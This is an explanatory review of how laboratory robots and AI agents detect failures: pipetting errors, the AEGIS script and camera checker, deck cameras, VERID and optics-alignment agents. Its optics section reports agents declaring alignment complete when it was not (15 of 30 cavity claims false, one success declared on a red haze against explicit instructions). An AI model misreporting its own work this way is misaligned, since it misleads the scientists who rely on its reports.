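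Suppose a script adds template to a sample well and then uses the same tip in the control. Both commands are legal and both volumes are correct, so the robot logs two successful transfers. Since PCR doubles the DNA with every cycle, a control that received a thousandth as much as the sample would give a signal only about ten cycles after the sample does (2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000). A scientist who saw that signal might blame the reagents and throw the plate away. Reusing a tip between two sample wells can be worse, because one sample contaminates the other while the control stays clean.

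*Open-source personal pipetting robots with live-cell incubation and microscopy compatibility* describes a robot whose reusable pipettes carried about 1 µL from one well to the next, as measured with a fluorescent dye. A single 3.5-second automated wash cut the contamination a thousandfold. That is enough for most experiments, but in PCR it delays the false signal by only ten cycles.

Failed transfers are silent because the OT-2 logs the plunger's movement, whether or not any liquid moved.

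### Pressure and liquid-level sensing

More expensive robots can detect many failed transfers. Hamilton, which makes liquid handlers, puts a pressure sensor in the air space between the liquid and the piston. In a normal aspiration, the pressure falls as the piston draws back and then settles a little below atmospheric pressure, which holds the liquid up in the tip. A clot makes the pressure dip much further. If the well runs dry, the pressure ends up too high, and foam makes it fluctuate erratically. The robot can report an error when the pressure crosses a set threshold.

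Tecan's *Liquid Detection Modes in Freedom EVO* describes similar monitoring and two ways to find the liquid's surface. One detects how the tip's electrical capacitance changes when it touches liquid, which works well for salty buffers but badly for distilled water. The other uses pressure and works for both. During the transfer, the robot compares the measured pressure with a simulated curve. According to Tecan, this shows the quality of a transfer "but not how much was transferred". False alarms are also possible, since Tecan's *Troubleshooting Pressure Monitored Pipetting PMP Errors* lists broken cables and leaks among the causes of error messages. Pressure also cannot reveal contamination, because water with a trace of DNA produces the same curve as clean water.

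Robots with these sensors are usually expensive. *Unlocking the efficiency of genomics laboratories with robotic liquid-handling* lists a Hamilton STAR at about $123,600 in 2020, whereas *Characterizing Microbiomes via Sequencing of Marker Loci* puts simple robots, including Opentrons models, below $20,000. The Flex, unlike the OT-2, has pressure sensors, and Opentrons' *Introduction* to the Flex says it can warn about empty wells. But according to Opentrons' *Can the Flex pipettes detect liquid height?*, only the two outermost channels of the eight-channel pipette have sensors. The 96-channel pipette also has them on only two channels, so the other 94 tips could draw air without any warning from those sensors.

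### Assay rules checked before the run

AEGIS, which Setty and colleagues published in July 2026, is meant to give the OT-2 some protection without changing the robot. One part checks the script before the run, and the other monitors the pipette tip through a webcam.

The script checker uses 22 written rules for five families of protocol, including serial dilution, PCR and the Bradford protein assay. One PCR rule requires a fresh tip between every template and the no-template control. A Bradford rule requires the robot to dispense the standards from weakest to strongest, which limits the effect of any carryover. A language model receives the rules, the script and a reference guide to Opentrons' functions. It checks the rules one by one and lists the wells where the script breaks them. The guide matters because a script can reuse a tip without mentioning tips, by leaving a setting at its default.

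The test used 24 protocols. Eleven were supposedly correct, and each of the other 13 had one planted bug. With the rules, all five models caught all 13 bugs.

They also flagged two of the "correct" protocols, both serial-dilution scripts from Opentrons' official tutorials. Setty and colleagues rechecked the scripts and found that they did reuse tips in a way that risked contamination. Some laboratories reuse tips deliberately, as the setting in Agilent's software allows, so how much this matters depends on the assay. The researchers relabelled both scripts as faulty, leaving 15 faulty protocols and nine sound ones, and recalculated the scores.

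| Model | False alarms with rules | Adjusted F1 with rules | False alarms without rules | Adjusted F1 without rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1 | 0.97 | 6 | 0.80 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 1 | 0.97 | 8 | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1 | 0.97 | 3 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 0.94 | 8 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 0.91 | 8 | 0.79 |

Without the rules, GPT-4o rejected nearly every script, including eight of the nine sound protocols. Its F1 was 0.79, only slightly above the 0.77 that a checker would score by rejecting all 24 scripts.

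The researchers also tried the rules without a model, using a program that searches scripts for fixed patterns. Its F1 score was 0.74, and it missed five of the 15 faulty protocols, mostly because it could not follow the code's logic through loops and functions. That score implies only two false alarms, so the program would be more useful in practice than rejecting every protocol, even though its F1 is lower.

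The comparison supports Setty and colleagues' conclusion that the rules, more than the choice of model, keep false alarms down. Nemotron, whose weights anyone can download, did as well as the best commercial models, although it took about 57 seconds per protocol on a free service, compared with about six for GPT-4o. Every planted bug broke a rule on the list, so perfect detection shows only that models can apply rules they have been given. They might still miss a mistake nobody had thought to list. The 13 single bugs also test at most 13 of the 22 rules.

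All five models are old as of December 2026, but newer ones still flag errors too often without such rules. *BioPRM* (2026) tested models on written biological protocols with planted errors. GPT-6-luna wrongly flagged 43% of the sound protocols and Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 50%. Each missed about a quarter of the faulty ones. Written protocols are vaguer than robot scripts, so these figures cannot be compared directly with those for AEGIS.

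Setty and colleagues describe excess warnings as the safe kind of error for a checker. That is fair for a single script, since somebody can dismiss a false warning in minutes. But a scientist who gets a warning on nearly every sound script will probably stop reading them.

### A camera on the deck

A person still has to load the deck, and a script checker cannot check what they loaded. *A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers* (Qiu, Kamrany and colleagues, 2026) describes a webcam system that checks the loaded deck on a Flex. Image-recognition models find each slot and identify the labware in it, and ordinary software compares the result with the expected layout. In one demonstration, the system detected that a tip rack was in the wrong slot. A full check took about two seconds on a laptop.

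The main test used a correctly loaded deck, so it measured false alarms, not missed mistakes. Of 348 labels, 95.1% matched the expected layout. Fifteen of the 17 errors occurred in the same slot, where the system confused two similar aluminium blocks. The 348 labels came from only 29 images, so at least half of the images contained a false mismatch. People would soon learn to ignore warnings about that slot, even when it held the wrong block.

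Lighting also affected accuracy. From one camera position, the system misidentified the block in all 25 images under one kind of light and in none of the 25 under another. Averaging over many images cannot remove an error that occurs in every image, but moving the camera or a lamp might.

Qiu and colleagues say that recording genuine setup mistakes would help establish how often the system catches them. The system cannot measure liquid volumes, spot a single missing tip or stop a run. Tecan's own deck camera compares a photograph of the deck with a stored one. According to Qiu and colleagues, the camera's manual lists plates rotated by 180 degrees, like the back-to-front dye plate in the table of failure classes, among the differences it cannot flag.

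### How AEGIS watches the pipette

During the run, AEGIS uses an ordinary webcam facing the front of the OT-2. For each well, it picks four images, one each of the tip drawing up liquid, carrying it, dispensing it and lifting away. A small detector finds the tip in each image, and the software crops and shrinks the area around it to 48 × 48 pixels. Each transfer becomes a list of 4 × 48 × 48 = 9,216 brightness values.

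Setty and colleagues had only 26 normal transfers to learn from, so they chose a simple method called principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the main ways in which normal transfers differ from each other. It summarises a new transfer in 15 numbers and then rebuilds the images from those numbers. The anomaly score is the squared difference between the original values and the rebuilt ones:

score = Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̂*ᵢ)²

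The model should reconstruct normal transfers accurately but do badly on a tip that still holds dye after dispensing, because none of the normal examples looked like that. More complex neural networks did worse with so few examples, because they learned to reconstruct the failures as accurately as the normal transfers.

In a live run, the first six wells, which are assumed to be free of faults, set the range of normal scores. Later wells within that range pass without further checks. Wells outside it go to Claude Opus 4.7, as do wells where the detector finds no tip. Claude serves here as a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. It is prompted to give a sceptical, a routine and an expert assessment. The robot pauses if any of the three verdicts is "fail", but never because of the anomaly score alone.

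### Results on recorded transfers

The researchers tested the anomaly score on recordings before adding Claude. With the larger, 1,000 µL pipette, they had 62 usable transfers, including 36 planted failures. They tested each plate with a model fitted to the normal transfers on the other plates, and set the alarm threshold from that plate's first normal well.

The anomaly score ranked failures above normal transfers fairly well. Its average precision, which summarises the share of alarms that are true across all possible thresholds, was 0.89. Random scores would give about 0.58, the share of failures in the set.

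The chosen threshold worked much less well. It caught 23 (64%) of the 36 failures but also flagged six (60%) of the ten normal transfers not used to set the thresholds. Its F1 was 0.71, whereas flagging all 46 transfers would have produced an F1 of 0.88. With only ten normal transfers, the false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 83%. Even so, the F1 of 0.71 is not evidence that the alarm could tell good transfers from bad ones at this threshold.

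The alarm caught more of the partial dispenses when more liquid stayed in the tip. It caught all three that left three-quarters of the liquid, two of three that left half, and one of three that left a quarter. It also caught five of six transfers in which the robot dispensed nothing, but only one of six air bubbles.

With the small 20 µL pipette, F1 fell to 0.47 and the alarm caught only 31% of the failures. Setty and colleagues attribute this to the thin tip covering too few pixels in the camera image. But the two figures together imply a precision close to 1, so there were few or no false alarms. When failures are rare, an alarm that misses many of them but seldom goes off by mistake can be more useful than the one for the large pipette.

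### Planted faults in live runs

Setty and colleagues then ran the whole system on an OT-2 with the larger pipette, planting one fault in each run. They did five runs for each combination of fault and liquid. They also tried sending Claude every well after the first six.

| Planted fault | Liquid | Caught when the score selects wells for Claude | Caught when Claude judges every well |
|---|---|---|---|
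| Missing tip | Red dye | 5/5 | Not run separately |
| Partial dispense | Red dye | 3/5 | 5/5 |
| Partial dispense | Yellow dye | 3/5 | 5/5 |
| Partial dispense | Water | 0/5 | 1/5 |
| No liquid drawn up | Red dye | 3/5 | 2/5 |

With five runs, even a 5/5 result is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 57%. The missing-tip result is the most convincing because the detector only has to check whether a tip is present.

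A partial dispense leaves a visible column of dye in the tip, which Claude recognised every time it saw the images. It had more trouble when the robot had drawn up nothing, because the tip is also empty after a successful transfer. The evidence is in the earlier image, taken as the tip moved to the well, but Claude gave too much weight to the final image.

Water is the most important weakness, since many laboratory liquids are just as clear. A camera can detect very little of a transparent liquid in a transparent tip, and Claude gave its verdicts on water with only medium or low confidence. Setty and colleagues argue that the anomaly score can still detect such failures from the shape of the image. Their evidence is weak, because in the water recordings the score flagged eight of the 12 failures but also six of the ten normal transfers. Their proposed remedy, photographing the plate from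 above after the run, seems more promising because it would show the liquid that arrived.

Having Claude judge every well costs about $10.33 for a 96-well plate. The researchers project $1.63 if Claude judges only the wells selected by the anomaly score, which they assume will be about 16%. That share looks low. The normal range is the median of the six calibration scores plus or minus 0.7 times their median absolute deviation. Half of any set of scores lies within one median absolute deviation of the median, so if later wells vary as much as the calibration wells, more than half should fall outside the range, and the cost would exceed $5.

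### What a 13-second halt can prevent

Across nine runs, the OT-2 stopped an average of 13.27 seconds after the failed dispense. AEGIS waited 4.0 seconds for camera images and 5.5 seconds for Claude's answer. The robot then continued to the next point in the protocol where it could pause, which in these runs was when it dropped the used tip.

This is too late to save the failed well, but it can protect the rest of the plate if every well gets a new tip. In the twofold dye dilution, a short transfer into column 5 also makes columns 6 to 12 wrong. Halting before the next transfer would let someone correct column 5 first.

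If one tip is used for several wells, the robot may reach the next well in less than five seconds, before AEGIS returns a result. A tip with leftover liquid would then already have touched that well, and halting the robot could protect only the wells after it.

A faster model would help up to a point. *BioMARS* (2025), a robotic system for biology experiments, also uses a quick first check followed by a VLM. Its small vision model took 0.31 seconds, while GPT-4o took 3.80. Setty and colleagues expect that adding a similar quick model would make their verdicts three to five times faster in most cases. But unless they also shortened the four-second wait for images, even an instant answer would reduce the 9.5 seconds by a factor of only 2.4.

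### What an alarm means when failures are rare

More than half of the transfers in the AEGIS recordings were failures. On a working robot they should be much rarer, and this changes the meaning of an alarm. If *p* is the share of wells that fail, *s* the share of failures that trigger an alarm and *f* the share of sound wells that trigger one, then

share of alarms that are true = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

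For illustration, if one well in a hundred fails, then out of 10,000 wells, 100 fail and 9,900 are sound. If the alarm catches 64% of failures, as the anomaly score did for the large pipette, it catches 64 of those 100.

| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (measured on ten recorded transfers) | 64 | 5,940 | 1.1% |
| 5% (assumed) | 64 | 495 | 11% |
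| 1% (assumed) | 64 | 99 | 39% |
| 0.1% (assumed) | 64 | 10 | 87% |

In the recordings, 23 of 29 alarms (79%) were true. If one well in a hundred failed, the same detector would raise about 57 false alarms per 96-well plate, and only 1.1% of its alarms would be true. A well that passed the check would have a 0.9% chance of being bad, barely lower than the 1% for an unchecked well.

These figures are for the anomaly score alone. AEGIS asks Claude to confirm each alarm because the score would otherwise stop too many good runs, so the complete system should have a much lower false-alarm rate, though how much lower is unknown. The live runs had one false pause on a normal well, when Claude reported a failure in a water transfer that had worked. But false alarms had few chances to occur in these runs. In the one that Setty and colleagues illustrate, the first six wells were for calibration and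 the planted failure came in the eighth, with only one normal well in between.

Under these assumptions, the false-alarm rate would have to be below about 0.65% for at least half of the alarms to be true. About 460 normal wells in a row without a false alarm would be reasonable evidence that the rate is this low. That test takes only five plates of coloured water, so it is cheap for anybody who wants to rely on such a system.

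### Misplaced racks

Cameras have done better at checking whether a robot arm has put an object in the right place. *Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories* (Zhou, Veeramani and colleagues, 2025) describes work with a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool that carries racks and plates between instruments. After each placement, a camera takes a picture, and a VLM assesses whether the object is in place, which way it has shifted and whether the robot can correct it.

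The researchers moved racks and plates out of position by hand, took 540 images and trained a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B, on them. Its average score across the three questions rose from 42.9% to 97.9%. Before training, the model judged correctly whether the object was in place 77.7% of the time, but identified the direction of the shift only 25.5% of the time. In another 200 tests with objects moved by hand, the trained model made five errors. Zhou and colleagues attribute its mistakes to a rack that was the same colour as its holder and to cluttered backgrounds.

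No object slipped out of place by itself during these inspection tests. In a separate endurance test, the robot completed 600 pick-ups and insertions without a failure, which suggests a true failure rate below about 0.5%. If we assume LIRA wrongly flags 2% of good placements, it would produce at least four false alarms for every real one. False alarms may be tolerable when the robot only nudges the rack and looks again. They are more of a nuisance when LIRA reports a rotated rack, because the workflow then waits for a person.

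The same laboratory's safety system monitors people and fires instead of samples. *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports about 97% accuracy at spotting missing lab coats and people on the floor with the best combination of model and questions. It also reports 95% success at choosing where to send robots in an emergency, but only after ordinary software had removed the unsafe positions from the list. Without a list, the models succeeded in only 20% to 60% of trials and sometimes sent robots towards the fire. The paper concludes that these VLMs, both small, are not yet trustworthy enough to make safety decisions by themselves.

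### LabRobFail and unfamiliar laboratories

*LabRobFail*, published in July 2026, tests a wider range of robot-arm failures, all in simulation. Its software disturbs the arm's position, changes the friction or weight of objects, and skips or reorders steps. The researchers produced more than 20,000 recordings this way, from over 70 task scenarios such as pouring from a flask or closing a drying oven. Many recordings are paired, with one success and one failure from the same starting conditions.

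A model receives a grid of numbered images from several cameras and answers questions about them. The researchers compared general vision-language models with a version of Qwen3-VL-8B that they trained on these recordings.

| Model | Detected whether a failure occurred | Found the right frame | Named the type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.3% | 15.9% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.1% | 15.5% | 39.7% |
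| Qwen3-VL-8B, before training | 59.5% | 5.6% | 35.9% |
| Specialised model | 90.8% | 77.2% | 73.2% |

The recordings contain similar numbers of successes and failures, so GPT-5.4 did little better than chance at detecting failures. It had also helped write the answer key, but for that it had the simulator's record of each fault. This suggests that it had trouble seeing the faults in the images, not understanding what a failure is. The models in use in December 2026 are newer and may perform better.

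The specialised model lost much of its advantage in unfamiliar surroundings. It correctly detected 85.6% of outcomes in new scenes, but 71.0% when the objects were also new, compared with 62.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B without the extra training. It found the right frame in 41.4% of cases and named the right type of failure in 48.7%. All the training images came from the simulator, so a real laboratory would be a further change.

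If one task in a hundred fails and the specialised model is equally accurate on successes and failures, about one alarm in eleven would be true at its 90.8% accuracy in familiar scenes. At 71.0% accuracy, about one in forty would be.

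## Experiments in which the agent measures the result and corrects itself

A monitor such as AEGIS can halt a run, but someone still has to find out what went wrong. In several experiments published in September and October 2026, researchers left much of this work to the agent, which read the measurements, looked for the cause of any discrepancy and chose the next step. The agents did best when they knew roughly what a correct result looks like and could test an explanation by changing one thing at a time.

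### How VERID keeps track of the deck

The most detailed example is VERID, the digital twin that Delley and colleagues built at Google (*Grounding AI agents in biological reality*, Google Research, October 2026). VERID controls a Hamilton liquid handler with eight independent pipette channels, a plate reader, and a small robot arm that carries plates between them. The agent in the tests used a preview version of Gemini 4 Argon.

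VERID's server keeps a record of every plate, tip and well, including which liquid each well holds and how much. The record persists after a script ends, so the next script starts from the deck as the last one left it. Agents write protocols in blocks, such as one dilution series. Before a block can run, VERID simulates it on a copy of the current record, and it repeats this check when the agent sends the block to the robot. The robot receives the commands only if the block passes, so it never receives a block that draws from an empty well or pipettes into a lidded plate.

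During a run, VERID also saves the state of the deck, the commands, the instrument readings, and video from above and from the side, all timestamped by the same clock, so a person or an agent can look up the moment a particular well received its liquid.

VERID estimates the volumes in the record from the commands. If a tip picks up too little liquid and no sensor detects this, the record and the next simulation will both be wrong. Google's scientists also still check the protocols and supervise the robot, and the company calls the system a research prototype, according to *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026), a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*.

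### A dilution that fell short

Delley and colleagues tested VERID in three studies with food colouring and water. In the first, the agent made eleven-step twofold serial dilutions of red, yellow, blue and green dye. The plate reader showed that each step had diluted the dye by a factor of only 1.6 to 1.8 for blue and 1.4 to 1.5 for the other colours. At 1.45 per step, eleven steps dilute the dye about 60-fold instead of 2,048-fold. Duplicate series also disagreed with each other.

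The agent noticed the problem and attributed it to poor mixing. An operator then watched the side-view video alongside the command log and found two causes. The script lowered the tips to the bottom of the wells, where the dense dye had settled, so each transfer carried 68–70% of the dye forward instead of 50%. The dilution factor is the inverse of the fraction carried forward, and 1/0.69 is 1.45, which matches the measured value. Some tips also pressed flat against the bottom of the well and were blocked until they lifted, which explained why the duplicates disagreed.

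The agent's guess was partly right, since settled dye is badly mixed. But it could easily have led to the wrong repair, because extra mixing at the same height would have left the tips against the bottom. A person found both causes in this case, but VERID also puts the video in the agent's workspace, so a better agent might have found them itself.

The agent then rewrote the protocol to keep the tips 1.5 mm above the bottom and to mix by drawing liquid from low in the well and releasing it near the surface. The dilution factor rose to between 1.92 and 1.99, and the duplicates agreed to within 0.02. At 1.92 per step, the dye would still be about 57% too strong after eleven steps.

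The plate reader raised an error during this second run, after the robot had finished pipetting. VERID still recorded the plate as prepared, so the agent removed the plate from the reader, calibrated the empty chamber and completed the measurement without repeating the pipetting.

### A fault that followed the dry tip

In the second study, the agent had to bring four dye stocks to specified concentrations in long troughs. It first tried to lower all eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The simulation rejected the move because eight tips span at least 72.0 mm and the trough is 71.2 mm long. Within the same turn, the agent revised its plan to mix each trough with channels 1 to 7, which span 63.0 mm, and then take samples with four channels at a time.

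A communication fault interrupted the run while the robot was diluting the fourth dye. VERID had kept the state of the deck, so the agent continued from that point without repeating the first three dyes.

The results looked wrong in two ways. Wells from channel 8 absorbed 28–47% less light than the others, for every dye, and neighbouring dilution levels differed from the expected ratio by 15–20%. The obvious explanation for the first problem was a faulty channel. The agent stopped the protocol and designed a test of that explanation, using one of the green dye's wavelengths:

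| Preparation | Result |
|---|---|
| All eight tips dry | All channels read about 1.58 |
| Channels 1–7 mix the trough first | Channel 8 reads 1.63, about 28% below the others |
| Channels 2–8 mix the trough first | Channel 8 reads 2.20, and channel 1 now reads 1.58, about 29% below the others |

The deficit moved with the dry tip, so channel 8 was working properly and had been the only channel delivering the right amount. Mixing the trough had coated the inside of the other seven tips with concentrated dye, which washed off in the wells and added 4.9 µL to the intended 12 µL, about 41% too much. This coating also explains much of the second problem, because wells that should have received 24 and 12 µL got 28.9 and 16.9 µL, a ratio of 1.71 instead of 2.

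More replicates of the original measurement would have reproduced the bias. The simulation could not have predicted it either, because it does not model liquid clinging to a tip. The agent was also lucky that one tip stayed dry and served as an accidental control. If the trough had been a millimetre longer, all eight tips would have mixed the dye and all eight channels would have delivered the same 41% excess.

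An operator chose which of the protocol's limitations the agent should accept and which it should try to overcome, but the agent itself found the cause of the carryover. This agent had an advantage over the one in the dilution study because it could distinguish a bad channel from wet tips by swapping the channels.

### Identifying dyes with a camera

The third study tested whether an agent improves when it can look at its results and try again. An automated program prepared four two-dye mixtures, and the agent had to work out what was in them. It had the pure dyes for comparison, one 96-well plate, a limited number of tips and an overhead colour camera. Single-cycle agents had to commit to the whole experiment at once, while multi-cycle agents could inspect the images and then choose further tests.

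The camera records only red, green and blue light, which gives three numbers for four possible dyes, so some mixtures are easy to confuse. For example, a mixture of yellow and blue gives a reading much like that of green. An agent can distinguish them only by measuring how the colours change at different strengths.

A plate reader measured sealed samples of each mixture to provide the true composition, which the agents never saw. The score compares the share *s* of each dye in the agent's answer with its true share. It first converts the shares to weights, which reduces the influence of small amounts:

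τᵢ = √(*s*ᵢ + 0.03) / Σⱼ √(*s*ⱼ + 0.03)

The loss for one mixture is then

Σᵢ τᵢ(true) · ln[τᵢ(true)/τᵢ(answer)] + 0.03125 · (logit *w*(answer) − logit *w*(true))²

where *w* is the fraction of water and logit *w* = ln[*w*/(1 − *w*)]. The first term penalises wrong proportions of dye and the second a wrong total amount. Delley and colleagues average the loss over the four mixtures and multiply by 1,000, which gives a score in millinats. Zero is perfect.

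If a mixture contains equal parts of red and blue and the agent reports equal parts of red and green, the error adds 442 millinats to the score for that mixture, or about 110 to the average of four. Identifying the dyes correctly but reporting 10% dye in the well when it contains 20% adds only about 5 to the average. An agent that can't tell blue from green can report half red, a quarter blue and a quarter green, which adds about 26 to the average. A lower score can therefore come from more careful hedging as well as from better identification.

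| Challenge | Single-cycle agent | Multi-cycle agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 205 | 85 |
| 2A | 142 | 247 at first, 307 after four cycles |
| 2B, with lessons from 2A | 162 | 137 after one cycle, 58 after two |

In Challenge 2A, the extra cycles made the answer worse, and the multi-cycle agent ended with more than twice the loss of the agent that had only one attempt. It had tried to resolve the ambiguous mixtures by adding small amounts of concentrated dye, but these additions exceeded what the camera's red channel could record, and the pipette delivered such small volumes inconsistently. The agent could not see its score, so it had no direct way to know that its answers were getting worse.

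The agent noticed that its measurements no longer fitted its model. From these mismatches it worked out both problems, and it wrote down limits on dye strength and transfer volume for the next agent. That agent started with a few dilutions, picked the most likely pairs of dyes, and compared them with the unknown mixtures at four strengths. In the second cycle, the agent corrected a mistake it had made about the red and green mixture in the first.

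Delley and colleagues describe the fall from 307 to 58 as a more than fivefold improvement. However, the two agents analysed different mixtures, and some of the change could be because the second set was easier. The single-cycle scores are some evidence against this, since they worsened slightly, from 142 to 162, even though the second agent also inherited lessons.

A larger problem is that each score comes from one run. The gap between 205 and 85 in Challenge 1 is about what an agent would lose by getting one dye wrong in one mixture, so a second attempt by the same two agents could plausibly reverse their order. The scores show that feedback can help or harm, but they do not reliably estimate how much it helps on average.

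Gomez, Bittner and colleagues (2026), in *HERA*, give an idea of how many repetitions such a comparison needs. They asked six models to plan the same measurement of a graphene device up to 20 times with their laboratory's reference notes and up to 20 times without. On average, the notes improved the plans of all six models. But when a plan made with the notes was paired with one the same model made without them, the plan with notes was both better and quicker in 45% of pairs, and the plan without notes in 5%. In the other half, neither plan was both better and quicker. The planned measurements didn't have to be carried out, so this was much cheaper than repeating a dye experiment.

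### Aligning lasers from images

*Vision-Language Agents for Active Perception in Optics Laboratories* (Lopez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) reports repeated trials on real optical equipment. Vision-language models adjusted motorised mirrors at MIT using only camera images and the history of their own commands. Each model started from the same ten misalignments in each of its tasks.

The first task used an interferometer, which splits a laser beam in two and recombines the halves. The agent had to bring both beams to the centre of the image. The second task used a two-mirror cavity. The camera showed a bright beam and a much fainter one, and the agent had to lay the faint beam over the bright one. The faint beam's disappearance is ambiguous because it happens both when the beam is aligned and when it has left the image. The third task used a relay of four mirrors. At the start no light reached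 the end of the path, so the agent had to use a robot arm to move the camera to places where the beam was visible.

| Task and measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interferometer, mean final error in pixels | 75 | 161 | 182 (Claude Sonnet 5) |
| Cavity, successful runs | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 (Qwen3-VL 32B) |
| Relay, successful runs | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | Not tested |

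Ten runs are enough to show that the two stronger models can do these tasks, but too few to rank the models. If they were equally good, a gap as wide as 9 to 6 would still occur by chance roughly three times in ten.

The agents' reports of success were much less reliable than their alignment. In the cavity task, all three models declared the job complete in every run, but only 15 of the 30 declarations were true. GPT-5.6 Sol's one failure in the relay began when it mistook a diffuse red speckle for the beam, and it eventually declared success while the camera showed only a red haze. Lopez and colleagues had stated in the prompt that speckle alone is not a centred beam and that the agent must not finish on such an image. A short program that required a compact bright spot before accepting the declaration might have prevented this error. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories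 for the Life Sciences* (2026) argues more generally for instrument evidence that software can check, with people verifying the results.

In successful runs, the agents often resolved an ambiguous image by moving part of the setup and checking what changed. During one cavity run, GPT-5.6 Sol first mistook a fixed background feature for the faint beam, then rejected it because it stayed still when the mirror turned. After finding the real beam and calculating where the two beams should overlap, it moved the beam to either side of that point to confirm the position. The swapped-channel test on the pipettes used the same logic.

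The models had a lot of help with this method. The interferometer and cavity prompts included instructions to identify a beam by moving its mirror, find positions on both sides of the target, and distrust a beam that had simply vanished. The cavity prompt also specified which motor controlled which direction. The relay prompt described the layout and camera positions but left the order of work to the agent, and both models worked out that they should start at the first mirror and follow the beam. Lopez and colleagues did not test the models without this guidance, so the success rates apply to models with an expert's instructions. Qwen failed every time on the cavity despite having the same prompt.

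The researchers also compared GPT-5.6 Sol, in simulation only, with two conventional search methods: random search, which tries settings blindly, and Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to predict which settings are worth trying next. The Bayesian method received the exact alignment error from the simulator, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol received only images. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with the smaller error on the interferometer. On the cavity, the Bayesian method was slower at first but eventually more precise.

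On the relay, neither conventional method got the beam to the fourth mirror. Their camera stayed at the end of the path, where every setting that failed to deliver light received the same score, so the Bayesian method had nothing to learn from. This is good evidence that moving the camera helps. It only weakly supports using a language model, because a simple program could also move the camera along the path and align one mirror at a time. The simulated relay included only the nine starting positions that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved in the laboratory.

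Lopez and colleagues calculated the final error for the interferometer and the cavity from the commanded motor positions and an earlier calibration, so a motor that slipped would make the score slightly wrong. A large scoring error is unlikely for the interferometer because they inspected its final images by hand.

### When an agent should decline to give a number

A measurement can also fail during analysis. In *Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories*, Wakabayashi and Ogawa (2026) gave 203 stored spectra of gallium oxide films to GPT-5.6 Sol. Each spectrum recorded how much light a film let through at different photon energies. An existing script calculated the Urbach energy from each spectrum. This value describes how gradually absorption fades below the energy where the film starts to absorb strongly, and a lower value generally indicates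 a more orderly film.

Just below that edge, the absorption α should follow

ln α = *hν*/*E*ᵤ + *C*

where *hν* is the photon energy, *E*ᵤ the Urbach energy and *C* a constant. A plot of ln α against photon energy is then a straight line with slope 1/*E*ᵤ. The script looked for a straight stretch with at least eight points and an R² of at least 0.995, where 1 means that the points lie exactly on a line. It found one in 183 spectra and failed in 20.

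The agent could accept the script's value, adjust the fit, or return no value. Wakabayashi and Ogawa did not let it change the data, lower the R² requirement below 0.989, or move the fitted stretch far from the edge, and they allowed it three attempts per spectrum. The agent accepted all 183 original values, recovered values for 16 of the 20 failures, and returned none for the other four. One of those four spectra had several broad shoulders and no clear edge, so a straight line through any part of it would have had little physical meaning.

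The agent was right to decline under these rules, but its results may be due mostly to the rules. Nine of the 16 repairs only lowered the R² requirement, and four more lowered it and moved one end of the fitted range. An ordinary program that tried the permitted settings in turn would probably have found most of the same fits. It would also have returned nothing for at least three of the four spectra that the agent declined, because the best permitted fits for those three reached an R² of only 0.939, 0.978 and 0.981. Wakabayashi and Ogawa did not test such a program, so it is unclear how much the model's judgement added.

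One recovered value, for sample 177, looks doubtful. The agent needed all three attempts and arrived at 1,573 millielectronvolts, nearly three times the next highest repaired value. The fit used nine points, and the plot curved when the agent included more. The agent recorded this as a caveat but still returned the number. In a live campaign, the caveat would have no effect if software chose the next film from the number alone.

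The study also did not test silent errors. The agent only had to intervene after the script had visibly failed, and Wakabayashi and Ogawa acknowledge that they did not establish whether it can spot a fit that succeeds numerically but is physically wrong. The agent accepted all 183 values, which would be worrying if any were wrong. Adding spectra with known defects would test whether it can detect such errors.

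### Wrong diagnoses and missing controls

An agent may notice that something is wrong and still choose the wrong explanation. In the microscope study by Cheng and colleagues, an operator secretly bent the tip before a run. The agent at first reported seeing the crystal's atomic lattice, but the operator rejected the claim. The agent later noticed odd spikes in the current and suggested that a second point on the tip was touching the surface, but it never suggested that the tip was bent. The operator, who knew about the bend, also failed to get a good image, and the agent's data may not have been enough to identify the cause.

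The next run used a straight tip, but the agent could not find a clean patch of crystal and recommended replacing or reshaping the tip. The operator instead turned the sample holder by 120 degrees, which exposed a new area. The agent then finished in 29 minutes with only one mild treatment of the tip, so the tip had probably been close to usable. A person has to turn the holder by hand, and nobody had taught the agent that this was an option.

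Agents can also stop measuring too early and report a false negative. Gomez and colleagues asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 to look for superconductivity, the complete loss of electrical resistance, in a graphene device that an expert already knew to be superconducting. In one session the agent stopped its search just short of the region where the resistance disappears, and concluded that the device did not superconduct. It found the region after a single message pointing out that it had not covered the whole range. The researchers then added advice to cover the entire accessible range before reaching a negative conclusion, and in later sessions the agent found the superconductivity without help.

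Their reference notes contain a related rule that a feature counts as absent only if the measurement could have detected it. In a separate test, the agent had to determine how the layers of a graphene device were stacked. One expected signal was missing, and the agent treated it as undetected rather than absent because its measurement was too coarse to show it. A finer measurement later found the signal. On another device, every agent at first misread the same pair of resistance peaks. The agents with the notes used other evidence to determine the stacking and got it right, while Claude Opus 5 without the notes relied on one of the peaks and named the wrong stacking order.

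Without the right controls, an agent can mistake an artefact for progress and pursue it. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (Cutts, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that designed short DNA strands to bind to myoglobin, a muscle protein. The raw data appeared to show steady progress over three rounds, as the share of strands that became at least twice as common after the binding step rose from 6.5% to 12.4% and then 29.9%.

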